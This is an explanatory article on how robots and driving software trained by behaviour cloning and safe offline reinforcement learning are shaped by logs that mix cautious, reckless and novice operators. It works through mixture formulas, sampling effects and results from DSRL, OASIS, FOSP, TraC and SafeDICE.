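# Learning safe behaviour from logs that mix cautious and reckless operators

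## What a learner copies when its teachers differ

Many AI systems learn their behaviour from logs, which are records of what people or other programs did in the situations they met. Driving software learns from recorded trips, robot arms from sessions in which a person steered them by remote control, and chatbots from replies that people wrote. Learning this way needs no trial and error, which is much of its appeal where a mistake could hurt someone. But a log often mixes records from careful people, skilful people who take chances, and people still learning the job, without marking whose is whose. The trained system's behaviour depends on who supplied the data, how much they supplied, and in which situations.

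An operator here is the person or program whose actions a log records, such as a driver, a clinician, a robot's remote pilot or the author of a chat reply. Three kinds of operator behave differently at a stop sign at a quiet junction. A cautious operator stops fully, looks, and moves off, perhaps more slowly than necessary. A reckless operator also looks, but sees a gap and rolls through at 10 km/h. This driver is skilled, nearly always gets away with it, and arrives sooner. A novice operator means to stop but brakes late and ends up past the line. The reckless driver and the novice can look much the same in a log, since both crossed the line while moving. But the reckless driver will roll through the next sign too, whereas the novice's next mistake may be a stall or a needlessly hard stop.

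A run, which papers usually call a trajectory, is one complete recorded episode. Each step includes the state (the situation as the sensors captured it), the action the operator took, and often a reward for progress on the task and a cost for anything unsafe. The learner has to produce a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An operator's share is the fraction of the training data that comes from that operator or kind of operator. The driving figures below are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

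### Copying the log and improving on it

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded action as the correct answer for the state in which it was taken. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this for driving, where the state is a set of sensor readings or a bird's-eye view of the road, and the action is a steering, throttle or brake command. Training adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded state matches the recorded action. The usual measure of mismatch is squared error for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and cross-entropy for discrete ones. Cross-entropy penalises the network for giving the recorded action a low probability.

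Standard behaviour cloning does not take outcomes into account, so a rolled stop counts as a correct answer just as a full stop does. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that the standard objective gives every recorded state-action pair the same weight. Drivers who supply more records therefore have more influence on what the learner copies. Suppose cautious and reckless drivers each make half the trips along one route, and a cautious trip takes 12 minutes while a reckless one takes 8. If the car records at a steady rate, the cautious drivers supply 60% of the records and so get 60% of the weight in training, even though they make only half the trips.

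Cloning keeps a policy close to behaviour that operators have shown, but the policy often cannot do better than the operators it copies. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a serious drawback when those operators were not experts. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by learning from the same fixed log which actions lead to good outcomes, without trying any new actions. A typical method estimates the total reward expected after taking each action in each state, called the value of that state-action pair, and then shifts the policy towards actions with high values.

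*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if the log already contains good complete runs, the method only has to copy them. Otherwise it must combine parts of different runs. One driver may merge onto the motorway well but roll through every stop sign, while another stops at every sign but merges badly. No run in that log is good throughout, but a policy could learn merging from the first driver and stopping from the second.

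A better policy has to act differently from the log, so the method must estimate what would have happened if someone had done something else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, puts these counterfactual questions at the core of the problem. Nobody in the log crossed the junction at 80 km/h, so the estimated value of doing so could be almost anything. A method that picks the action with the highest estimated value will pick this one if its value is overestimated by enough.

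An operator's support is the set of state-action pairs that the operator produces with non-zero probability. A log's coverage is how much of the relevant range of situations and actions it contains. *ASTRO* (2025) describes offline reinforcement learning as a dilemma between earning more reward and staying within the log's support. Methods manage this dilemma by penalising unfamiliar actions or by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

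Safety enters as a second total. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa ,$$

where $\tau$ is a run produced by following the policy $\pi$, $R$ is the run's total reward, $C$ is its total cost, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. Let each rolled stop cost 1 and let a trip pass 20 stop signs. A policy that rolls through 10% of them has an expected cost of 2, so a limit of 1 excludes it and a limit of 2 lets it through. The limit applies to an average. A policy that rolls through all 20 signs on one trip in ten, and through none on the other nine, also has an expected cost of 2. Some researchers therefore set the limit at zero, which leaves no room for such trades.

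Methods for learning from logs usually add a constraint that keeps the policy within some distance of the behaviour policy, the process that generated the data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) states the problem this way for a log that contains both safe and unsafe runs. In a mixed log, the behaviour policy is a blend of all the operators, so the constraint that keeps the learner from extrapolating far beyond the data also pulls it towards that blend.

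In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, which it can only do by breaking the limit. In their analysis, a learner becomes unsafe if it stays close to tempting data and ineffective if it stays close to conservative data, which has low cost and low reward. Giving more weight to safe, rewarding records helped when coverage was complete, but it worked poorly when the log held only tempting data, because those records were missing.

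### Whose actions the clone copies in a given state

A clone of a log that is 90% cautious and 10% reckless will act cautiously 90% of the time in every state only if all the operators visit every state equally often.

Let operator $i$ supply a share $w_i$ of the records, spend a fraction $d_i(s)$ of its recorded time in state $s$, and take action $a$ there with probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$. A record picked at random from the log shows operator $i$ in state $s$ taking action $a$ with probability $w_i\, d_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$. Adding this up over the operators gives the frequency of the pair $(s,a)$ in the whole log, and dividing by the frequency of $s$ gives the mix of actions that the log contains for that state:

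$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s), \qquad p(i \mid s) = \frac{w_i\, d_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j\, d_j(s)} .$$

Cloning converges on this mix when it predicts probabilities. With unlimited data, its training objective amounts to minimising the distance between the policy's action probabilities and those in the log, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. The same state-dependent mixture appears in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025). In this mixture, an operator's influence in a state is its share times how often it visits that state, rescaled so that the influences add up to one.

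Now suppose reckless drivers supply 10% of the data and spend 5% of their time in near-collisions, while cautious drivers supply 90% and spend 0.1% of theirs there. In a log of one million records:

| Kind of moment | Cautious records | Reckless records | Reckless fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 899,100 | 95,000 | 9.6% |
| Near-collision | 900 | 5,000 | 84.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the clone is about as cautious as you would expect from the overall shares of cautious and reckless drivers. In near-collisions, however, about 85% of the examples it copies came from reckless drivers. If cautious drivers brake 95% of the time in such moments, while reckless drivers brake only 20% of the time and otherwise keep going, the clone brakes about 31% of the time. Weighting the two groups by their overall shares would give 87.5%.

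A small share of reckless drivers is enough to produce this effect. With the same visit rates, they would account for half of the near-collision records if they supplied just 2% of the log. Part of being careful is staying out of such states, so careful people are likely to have the least influence on the safety-critical part of a log. An audit that reports only overall shares will not show this.

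The formula is exact only in the limit. A real network shares what it learns between similar states, so cautious braking recorded in less urgent moments may add to what it learns from 900 cautious records of near-collisions. If the logs don't record who the operator was, the learner can also get cause and effect wrong, because the same person shaped both the current situation and the current action. This problem is called confounding.

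### Sampling, voting and averaging

A cloned policy assigns probabilities to actions, so it needs a rule for choosing one action at a time. That rule can affect the learner's behaviour as much as the mix of operators does.

In the stop sign example, suppose the clone has learned to roll through with probability 10%. If it samples each action at random from these probabilities, independently at each of 20 signs, it has a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance of stopping properly at all of them. It therefore rolls through at least one sign on about 88% of trips. If it always takes the most probable action, it rolls through none.

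Suppose the 10% of stops that were rolled all came from reckless drivers who roll every sign, while cautious drivers never roll one. Then nine in ten trips in the log contain no rolled stop. The sampling clone averages the same two violations per trip, but 88% of its trips include at least one, because it decides separately at each sign, whereas each driver in the log behaves the same way throughout a trip. A policy that could see its own recent actions might keep to one style for a whole trip, and then only about 10% of its trips would include a rolled stop.

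Always taking the most common action makes the clone safer at the stop signs. But in the near-collision, where the clone would otherwise press on 69% of the time, this rule makes it press on every time. The rule works as a majority vote, weighted by how often each operator was in that situation.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, a study of chess-playing models, analysed this vote for the simpler case in which all experts see the same situations equally often. They proved that sampling from the blend can never have a higher expected reward than the best single expert, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Concentrating on the most probable action, however, can beat every expert. In one of their cases, a single expert usually plays the best action but sometimes picks at random. The random errors are spread across different actions, so the best action remains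 the most probable and the vote selects it.

This result helps with novices, whose mistakes tend to differ from one another, but not with reckless operators, who repeat the same habits. The learner copies those habits in situations where reckless operators are the majority. The proofs also assume equal visits to every situation, an assumption that fails in the near-collision example.

A setting called temperature allows behaviour between the two rules. It usually works by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 1$ the policy samples from the probabilities it learned, and as $T$ approaches zero it always takes the most common action. At $T = 0.5$ the rate of rolled stops drops from 10% to about 1.2%, and the chance of at least one in 20 stops falls from 88% to 22%.

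Averaging is a different effect, and it comes from the training objective. A network that minimises squared error and outputs a single number will output the mean of the recorded actions. If half the drivers avoid an obstacle by swerving 30 degrees left and half by swerving 30 degrees right, the mean is zero degrees, straight into the obstacle. If 70% go left, the mean is 12 degrees left, which may still hit it. The result is less dramatic at the stop line, where nine full halts and one crossing at 10 km/h average to 1 km/h. The clone therefore creeps over the line at every sign, which no driver in the log did.

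Datres and colleagues produced this failure on purpose in four simulated navigation tasks, where the demonstrations split into 2, 4, 16 and 16 distinct routes. A policy that predicts a single path averaged the routes and never succeeded on any of them. They then had a surgical robot grasp tissue, which could be done in two valid ways, and the averaging policy again succeeded 0% of the time. Another policy collapsed during training onto one of the two ways and still succeeded 85% of the time. It lost the other way, but a competent operator had demonstrated the one it kept.

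Generative policies, which turn random noise into a sampled action, can represent several routes at once. But some of their samples still fall between routes, because a smooth mapping from noise to actions has to cross the gap between them. On the two 16-route tasks, these policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with generative policies on 28 common robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The generative policies did better by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which demanded high precision. When the researchers replaced a generative policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, success on a block-pushing task fell only from 97% to 95%. Datres and colleagues estimated that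 most standard benchmark datasets contain barely more than one distinct option per situation.

Averaging recorded actions does harm where those actions split into distinct groups, but the usual test sets contain few such splits. A log that mixes cautious and reckless operators seems more likely to contain them than a benchmark whose demonstrators mostly agree, though neither study tested this.

### What disappears along with the unsafe records

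The obvious remedy is to delete the unsafe part of the log and clone the rest, and it often works. Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested it in *Certified Safety Curation* on fifteen simulated robot tasks from the datasets of Liu and colleagues. Cloning the whole log kept the average cost within the limit on two tasks, compared with twelve when they cloned only the runs whose total cost had stayed within the limit.

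The three failures show that training only on runs within the limit does not guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming-robot task, the clone had a cost of about 37, against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to a combination of training runs just under the limit and copying errors, which can lead a policy into situations that its training runs never reached.

Results get much worse when the deletion is more thorough. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all the unsafe data from 17 tasks of the same family. Plain cloning was then safe on none of the tasks, and five existing methods, most built for safe offline learning, were each safe on between zero and three.

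This is partly because a method that learns what is dangerous from recorded violations now has none to learn from. Every state in the log has a cost of zero, so all of them look equally safe, and a method that seeks reward goes wherever it is highest. One such method ended with more than twice the average cost of plain cloning.

The other part of the explanation concerns states that Xue and colleagues call safe but infeasible. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a wall, it has not broken any rule, but no action can prevent a crash. Robot logs include such states when a supervisor halts the machine just before impact, because the data then contain the approach but not the crash that would have marked it as dangerous.

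The two studies' results may also differ so much because Haroon and Fleming discarded whole over-limit runs, including the approach to each violation. When they filtered short segments instead, cloning was safe on two of fifteen tasks rather than twelve, even with full safety labels. Xue and colleagues also set a stricter pass mark.

Their own remedy was to supply the missing knowledge. They used a language model to turn a plain-English description of the danger into a deliberately strict cost function, which they checked against 100 unsafe samples per task. They then used a simulator learned from the log to generate the violations that the log lacked. With these additions, three of the existing methods became safe on 8, 12 and 15 of the 17 tasks, but earned less reward. The safest method's average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, although the 0.50 had come from unsafe behaviour.

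Discarding reckless operators' records removes information about danger, and it can also remove examples of how to escape it. In the driving example, it removes 5,000 of the 5,900 near-collision records. The clone is better off without these records if the reckless drivers mostly press on, but if they are good at escaping, the log loses most of its examples of escape. The clone may still need those examples, because its own small errors can lead to near-collisions even if the remaining drivers rarely had them.

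Demonstration data contain few recoveries, meaning returns from trouble to a familiar state. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes. They then collected recoveries deliberately by having a person watch the robot work, take over when failure looked imminent, steer it back to a familiar position and complete the step from there.

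With five hours of data, the team's robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system reached 75% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so comparing the hours gives only a rough ratio. But in the team's own comparison on this task, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations.

Much of the gain comes from retrying. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and attempts are independent, three attempts all fail only 6.4% of the time. But a recovery, taken by itself, undoes progress, so a filter that kept only efficient, successful behaviour would discard it.

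*EgoRecovery* (2026) reports that training examples near failure make robots more robust, but that collecting a varied set of them on real robots remains expensive. It uses recordings of people performing the recoveries instead. An ordinary mixed log already contains some recoveries of this kind in the runs of reckless and novice operators, alongside the habits and mistakes that got them into trouble.

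## Simulated robots trained on chosen mixes of safe and unsafe runs

In a simulator, researchers can choose how many safe and unsafe runs go into a log, train a policy on it, and count the violations without hurting anyone. Much of this work uses Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a collection by Liu and colleagues that also supplied the fifteen tasks in Haroon and Fleming's filtering experiment.

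### A benchmark with adjustable logs

DSRL contains 38 tasks from three simulators. Twenty-one come from SafetyGymnasium. In 16 of these, a small ground robot drives to goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or circles an area while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Eight come from BulletSafetyGym, where balls, cars, drones and legged robots run or circle within boundaries. The remaining nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with three kinds of road and three densities of traffic. Together the tasks have just over 75,000 recorded runs.

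The operators in these logs are programs. Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit and recording runs along the way. The programs behave like cautious operators under a tight limit and reckless ones under a loose limit. Runs from early in training probably look more like a novice's. The team then merged all the runs and thinned them out where many had nearly the same total cost and total reward.

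The DSRL paper shows each log as a cost-reward plot, where each dot is a run, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. The upper edge of the dots shows the most reward that any recorded run earned at each level of cost. If that edge keeps climbing beyond the cost limit, the best runs that broke the limit earned more reward than the best runs within it. Thinning the logs spreads the dots fairly evenly, so a DSRL log probably has more of the rare kinds of run than a log of ordinary work would. This favours methods that pick out good runs, since the log usually contains some.

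The benchmark also has three filters for altering a log. The first reduces the number of runs, the second deletes the runs in a chosen region of the plot, and the third simulates lucky runs by relabelling a small percentage of the high-cost runs (1%, 5% or 10%) as low-cost and high-reward. Most of the algorithms tested became safer as the log grew. Some did much worse when the log included the relabelled runs, earning less reward at a higher cost.

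Deleting a region of the plot can make a balanced log lopsided. To make a tempting log, the filter removes the better-rewarded half of the runs on the low-cost side, leaving safe runs that achieve little and unsafe runs that achieve a lot. To make a low-reward log, it removes the better-rewarded half of the runs on the high-cost side instead. In the BulletSafetyGym tasks, policies trained on tempting logs usually had high reward and high cost, while those trained on low-reward logs tended to be safer.

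### Asking for a cost at run time

The mix of runs in an ordinary clone's log fixes how much risk it takes. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which an overlapping team published in the same year as DSRL, lets the user choose a cost target after training. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and it reads a run as a sequence. At each training step, it learns to predict the operator's action from the state and two totals calculated from the log: the reward and the cost still to come in that run. At run time these totals are unknown, so the user supplies targets, and the program subtracts rewards and costs from them as they occur.

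Suppose that each rolled stop costs 1 and the user sets a cost target of 1. At first the network imitates drivers who still had one rolled stop ahead of them. After it rolls through a sign, the remaining target is zero, and it imitates drivers who committed no further violations. In the notation of the mixture formula, operator $i$'s influence in state $s$ becomes proportional to

$$w_i\, d_i(s)\, p_i(c \mid s),$$

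where $p_i(c \mid s)$ is the probability that this operator's run has a cost of $c$ still to come. A low target therefore shifts influence towards cautious operators without anyone having labelled them.

This stops working if the user asks for a combination of reward and cost that the log doesn't contain, because the network has to extrapolate. Luck is also a problem if the cost counts only crashes, because a reckless driver who happened not to crash gets the same label as a careful one.

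Liu and colleagues compared this method with cloning on all 38 tasks. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost. A reward of 0 is the worst total recorded for a task, and 1 is the best. A cost of 1 is at the limit.

| Training method | Tasks within the limit | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 7 of 38 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
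| Cloning only runs within the limit | 31 of 38 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 21 of 38 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

Policies cloned from only the safe runs stayed within the limit most often but collected the least reward. The per-task results show that they exceeded the limit on seven tasks, reaching up to 3.38 times the limit, although the paper's discussion says they stayed within it on every task. The Constrained Decision Transformer collected more reward in all three simulators but exceeded the limit on 17 tasks, 12 of them in SafetyGymnasium. Liu and colleagues note that it struggles with complex, highly random tasks, which is where luck would distort the labels most.

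A method can also count as "within the limit" even if it exceeds one of the limits, because the team tested each method under three limits, such as 10, 20 and 40, and averaged the ratios of cost to limit. For example, a policy with a cost of 15 under all three would score 0.875 and count as safe, although its cost is 50% above the strictest limit.

### When the good runs are missing

Yao and colleagues formally define the lopsided logs. Let $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ be the expected total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$, with later steps counting slightly less. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit. As before, a policy is tempting if it earns more reward than $\pi^*$ ($V_r^\pi > V_r^{\pi^*}$). It is conservative if it has both lower reward and lower cost than $\pi^*$ ($V_r^\pi < V_r^{\pi^*}$ and $V_c^\pi < V_c^{\pi^*}$). A log is tempting or conservative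 if the policy that produced it is. Many novices would fit neither definition, since they earn less reward than $\pi^*$ at a higher cost.

How far can a lopsided log push the learner's cost away from that of the best policy? The paper gives an upper bound with two terms:

$$\left|V_c^{\pi} - V_c^{\pi^*}\right| \le \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(d^{\mathcal D},\, d^*\right) + \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

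$C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a single step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and sets how quickly later steps lose weight, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective length of a run, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. The total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

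The first term compares the states in the log, $d^{\mathcal D}$, with the states that the best policy visits, $d^*$. A log from reckless drivers makes this term large if they spend much of their time in near-collisions. The second term compares the learner's actions with the best policy's actions in the states that the best policy visits. It stays large if a method forces the learner to act like the operators in a bad log.

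With $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier in front of each term is 200. If both distances are 0.01, the learner's cost can differ from the best policy's by at most 4. Once the distances add up to 0.5, the bound reaches 100, the maximum total discounted cost, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound also doesn't show whether the learner's cost is higher or lower than the best policy's, and a learner trained on a conservative log may be far from the best policy because it is safer.

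The proof is also limited by its assumption that the states the learner visits lie somewhere between those in the log and those the best policy visits. The bound does not cover a clone whose small errors lead it into states found in neither.

Both terms shrink if the training data look more like the best policy's behaviour. The team's reweighting, which weighted each run according to its total reward and cost, could not do this on a tempting log.

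For example, suppose a tempting log contains slow runs with a reward of 0.3 and a cost of 0, and fast runs with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 60. With a cost limit of 20, the best available weighting puts a third of the weight on the fast runs, for an average reward of 0.5. If the log also had runs with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 15, the weighting could concentrate on those, but reweighting cannot recover runs that have been deleted from the log.

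The team's method, OASIS, generates the missing data instead. It uses a diffusion model, a type of network best known for producing images by removing noise step by step. During training, the program adds noise to a short stretch of recorded states and trains the network to remove it, given the stretch's total reward and cost. It omits these totals a quarter of the time, so the network also learns what stretches look like in general.

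To generate a new stretch, the program starts from a real state in the log, fills the rest with noise, and sets a target reward and cost. At each step it compares the network's predictions with and without these targets, and amplifies the difference. Another network then infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more estimate the rewards and costs. BCQ-Lag, an existing safe offline learner, trains on the finished data.

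This can work because an unsafe run is rarely unsafe at every moment. In the circle tasks, a robot earns reward for following a circle and incurs a cost only when it goes past a boundary on either side. A run that exceeds the cost limit can still contain good stretches between the boundaries, which the model can combine with safer behaviour from slower runs.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on tempting logs for six BulletSafetyGym tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and three training runs from different random seeds. When BCQ-Lag trained on the original logs, its costs were 1.96 to 5.19 times the limit across the six tasks. When it trained on the generated data, its average cost was within the limit on every task. Its average reward fell from 0.78 to 0.55, though the higher figure came from unsafe behaviour. On one drone task, the reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13.

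On two of the tasks, results vary so much across the three seeds that at least one of the trained policies must have exceeded the limit, which the averages don't show.

The Constrained Decision Transformer stayed within the limit on only one of these six tasks, compared with four of the same six in DSRL's own tests, which used full logs. The two studies set somewhat different limits, but one would expect such a drop from a method that needs recorded examples of what the user asks for.

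### Why purely safe runs led to an unsafe policy

A tempting log lacks good runs but has plenty of violations, from which a network can learn to estimate costs. A log of purely safe runs lacks those violations. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) tried five ratios of safe to unsafe runs, keeping the log at 600 runs, on a navigation task in which a robot has to reach goals without hitting hazards or vases. The safe runs came from a program trained to respect costs, and the unsafe ones from a program trained to ignore them. This is close to choosing how much of a log comes from a cautious operator and how much from a reckless one.

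The learner builds a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see next and what reward and cost will follow. It uses imagined runs inside this model to estimate how good and how dangerous different situations are, and these estimates guide the policy.

Training only on safe runs produced a policy with high reward and high cost, while training only on unsafe runs produced one with low reward and low cost. Behaviour cloning would have produced roughly the reverse.

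Cao and colleagues trace this to the world model. When trained only on safe data, the model predicts no cost even near hazards, so the policy goes straight through them to reach reward. When trained only on unsafe data, the model generates so many dangerous situations that the policy avoids almost everything, including the goal.

The team also added runs by a program that acted at random. Mixed with safe runs, these lowered the cost after offline training, and mixed with unsafe runs, they raised the reward. Random driving presumably hits some hazards and misses others, so it adds some unsafe examples to the safe logs and some safe examples to the unsafe ones. This fits the team's explanation and suggests that a clumsy operator's records can help a learner even if copying them would work badly.

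The standard log for this task had 200 safe, 200 unsafe and 200 random runs. Offline training on it gave an average cost of 7.5 per run, compared with 367.1 for a similar learner that ignored cost. The sweep over ratios covers only one task and one learning method, with five seeds, so it shows that purely safe data can backfire but not how often this happens.

This result is compatible with the account given by Yao and colleagues, in which risky data make a learner risky and conservative data make it ineffective. The two kinds of learner use the log differently. A method that holds the policy close to recorded behaviour learns its actions from the log, including the risky ones. When a method instead chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, it uses the log to learn what is dangerous, and it may underestimate dangers that no operator ran into.

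Most methods do some of both. FOSP includes a term that keeps the policy near the recorded actions. When that term is strong, a wrong cost estimate does less harm because the policy cannot move far towards an action that wrongly looks good. However, a strong term also preserves more of the operators' bad habits. How much unsafe data is needed therefore depends on the method as well as the task.

In Xue and colleagues' experiment without unsafe data, one reward-seeking method did worse than plain cloning, which fits this account. But cloning failed too, so staying close to safe data does not guarantee safety.

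In the DSRL tests, the methods that estimate values were also too unsafe on some tasks and too cautious on others. One of them, CPQ, reached 12.51 times the cost limit on a button-pressing task. In MetaDrive it had almost no cost, but its average reward was below that of the worst recorded runs. Liu and colleagues point out that small errors in estimated reward seldom matter much in ordinary offline learning, but a cost limit makes errors in estimated cost much more serious. If the estimate is too low, the penalty for unsafe behaviour almost vanishes, and if it is too high, the policy becomes too cautious.

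Estimates of danger can be too high because the operator who supplied the data was unskilled. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, give the example of a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous. Their method instead trains a separate policy whose only aim is to stay safe, and judges each situation by how well that policy would cope. In the ideal case, this marks only dead ends as unsafe, such as when a car is already too close to a wall to stop. The method can then attribute a beginner's crash on a narrow road to bad steering rather than to the road, provided the log contains enough good steering to show that the road is passable.

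### Learning from failures without copying them

A learner might use unsafe runs as warnings by avoiding the behaviour in them. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) tested this as part of a method called TraC, which does not estimate costs. TraC sorts whole runs into two groups. The desirable group contains the safe runs with the most reward, meaning the top half in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym and the top quarter in MetaDrive. The undesirable group contains every unsafe run and, in SafetyGymnasium, the bottom half of the safe runs.

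The method first clones the whole log to get a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then trains a new policy $\pi$ by scoring each run:

$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The score rises as the new policy becomes more likely than the clone to take the actions in that run. Training raises the scores of desirable runs and lowers those of undesirable ones. An S-shaped function levels off the benefit, because otherwise the learner could keep gaining without limit by pushing the probability of a single bad action ever closer to zero.

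TraC kept the average cost within the limit on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, three more than cloning only the safe runs did, and it earned more reward than cloning in all three simulators. The gap was widest in MetaDrive, where TraC's average reward was 0.53 and cloning's was 0.18. The Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 0.42 there, but Gong and colleagues note that two tasks on which it broke the limit raised this figure. It averaged 0.29 on the seven tasks where it stayed within the limit.

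On three tasks, training the policy on both desirable and undesirable runs worked better than training it on either group alone. Desirable runs alone gave high reward at a relatively low cost, while undesirable runs alone gave very low reward and, in some cases, very high cost.

The poor result from undesirable runs makes sense, since knowing that one action is wrong leaves many alternatives, some of them worse. A driver who knows only that rolling through a stop sign at 10 km/h is wrong could stop or go through at 60. This also explains why purely unsafe data led to high costs here but to a low cost in *FOSP*. The world model in *FOSP* had learned to recognise danger, so its policy could avoid it. TraC's policy only moved away from the recorded actions, with no estimate of where the alternatives would lead.

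The initial cloning also matters. When Gong and colleagues skipped it on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, the average reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Although the clone had learned from the whole log, including the unsafe runs, it gave the policy a competent starting point.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, estimate the value of actions from both successful and failed runs, but train the policy to imitate only the successful ones. Their method builds on implicit Q-learning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated value in the situation. Failed runs can therefore influence the policy by changing these weights. For example, if some runs collided after passing through a certain gap, the estimated value of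 heading for that gap falls, and the learner gives less weight to successful runs that went the same way.

The team recorded a simulated robot using a laser scanner to cross a cluttered 10 by 10 metre room. The log had 200,000 samples, and those from successful runs outnumbered those from runs that ended in a collision by nine to one. The team trained the value estimates with only 1.5% of samples drawn from collisions, to avoid making the policy too timid. They then tested the policy in this room and two others, with three trials of 50 journeys in each room.

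| Training method | Success | Collision | Collision in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Values from both, actions from successes | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

Adding collisions to the training data in the ordinary way made the robot perform worse than training on successes alone. Adding them only to the value estimates lowered the overall collision rate by about 1.4 percentage points compared with successes alone, but this improvement is smaller than the reported spread of either method's results.

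The learner that mixed all the data was trained with collisions at their natural rate of 10%, while the new method used a rate of 1.5%. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the lower rate rather than from keeping failures out of the imitation step.

Wang and colleagues also tried the policies on a real wheeled robot and a four-legged one. The new method's policy reached its goals without colliding, while the others collided or got stuck. These tests were individual journeys, so they don't give a reliable collision rate.

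All the training data came from one trained program, so its collisions were probably mistakes by a fairly skilled operator. A log with reckless operators would be harder to divide this way, because the method counts a run as a success if it reaches the goal. The policy would therefore copy a run that passes close to an obstacle at full speed and still reaches the goal. Recorded collisions near similar obstacles could reduce the weight of those actions, but only if the log contains enough of them, and a skilled risk-taker may collide very rarely.

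## A large unsorted log and a few runs marked unsafe

TraC could sort runs into desirable and undesirable groups because the DSRL logs record the reward and cost of every run. Many logs of real work contain neither. An organisation may instead have a large collection of unsorted recordings, plus a few that it knows about because something went wrong. Jang, Kim and colleagues give two examples of the second kind in *SafeDICE*: recordings from cars that had accidents, and toxic chatbot replies that users reported.

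Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. A classifier gets labelled examples of only one class, along with an unlabelled mix of both. Here the labelled class is unsafe behaviour, and the learner has to work out which of the unsorted records to copy. It can't treat the whole unsorted log as safe, because the log also contains unsafe runs.

### Subtracting the unsafe part

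SafeDICE treats the unsorted log as a blend of safe and unsafe behaviour. Let $x$ be a state-action pair, let each $d(x)$ be the frequency of that pair in one set of data, and let $a$ be the unsafe share of the log. Then

$$d_{\text{log}}(x) = a\, d_{\text{unsafe}}(x) + (1-a)\, d_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

If the marked runs are typical of the unsafe behaviour in the log, they supply $d_{\text{unsafe}}$. Rearranging gives the behaviour to copy:

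$$d_{\text{safe}}(x) = \frac{d_{\text{log}}(x) - a\, d_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}{1-a}.$$

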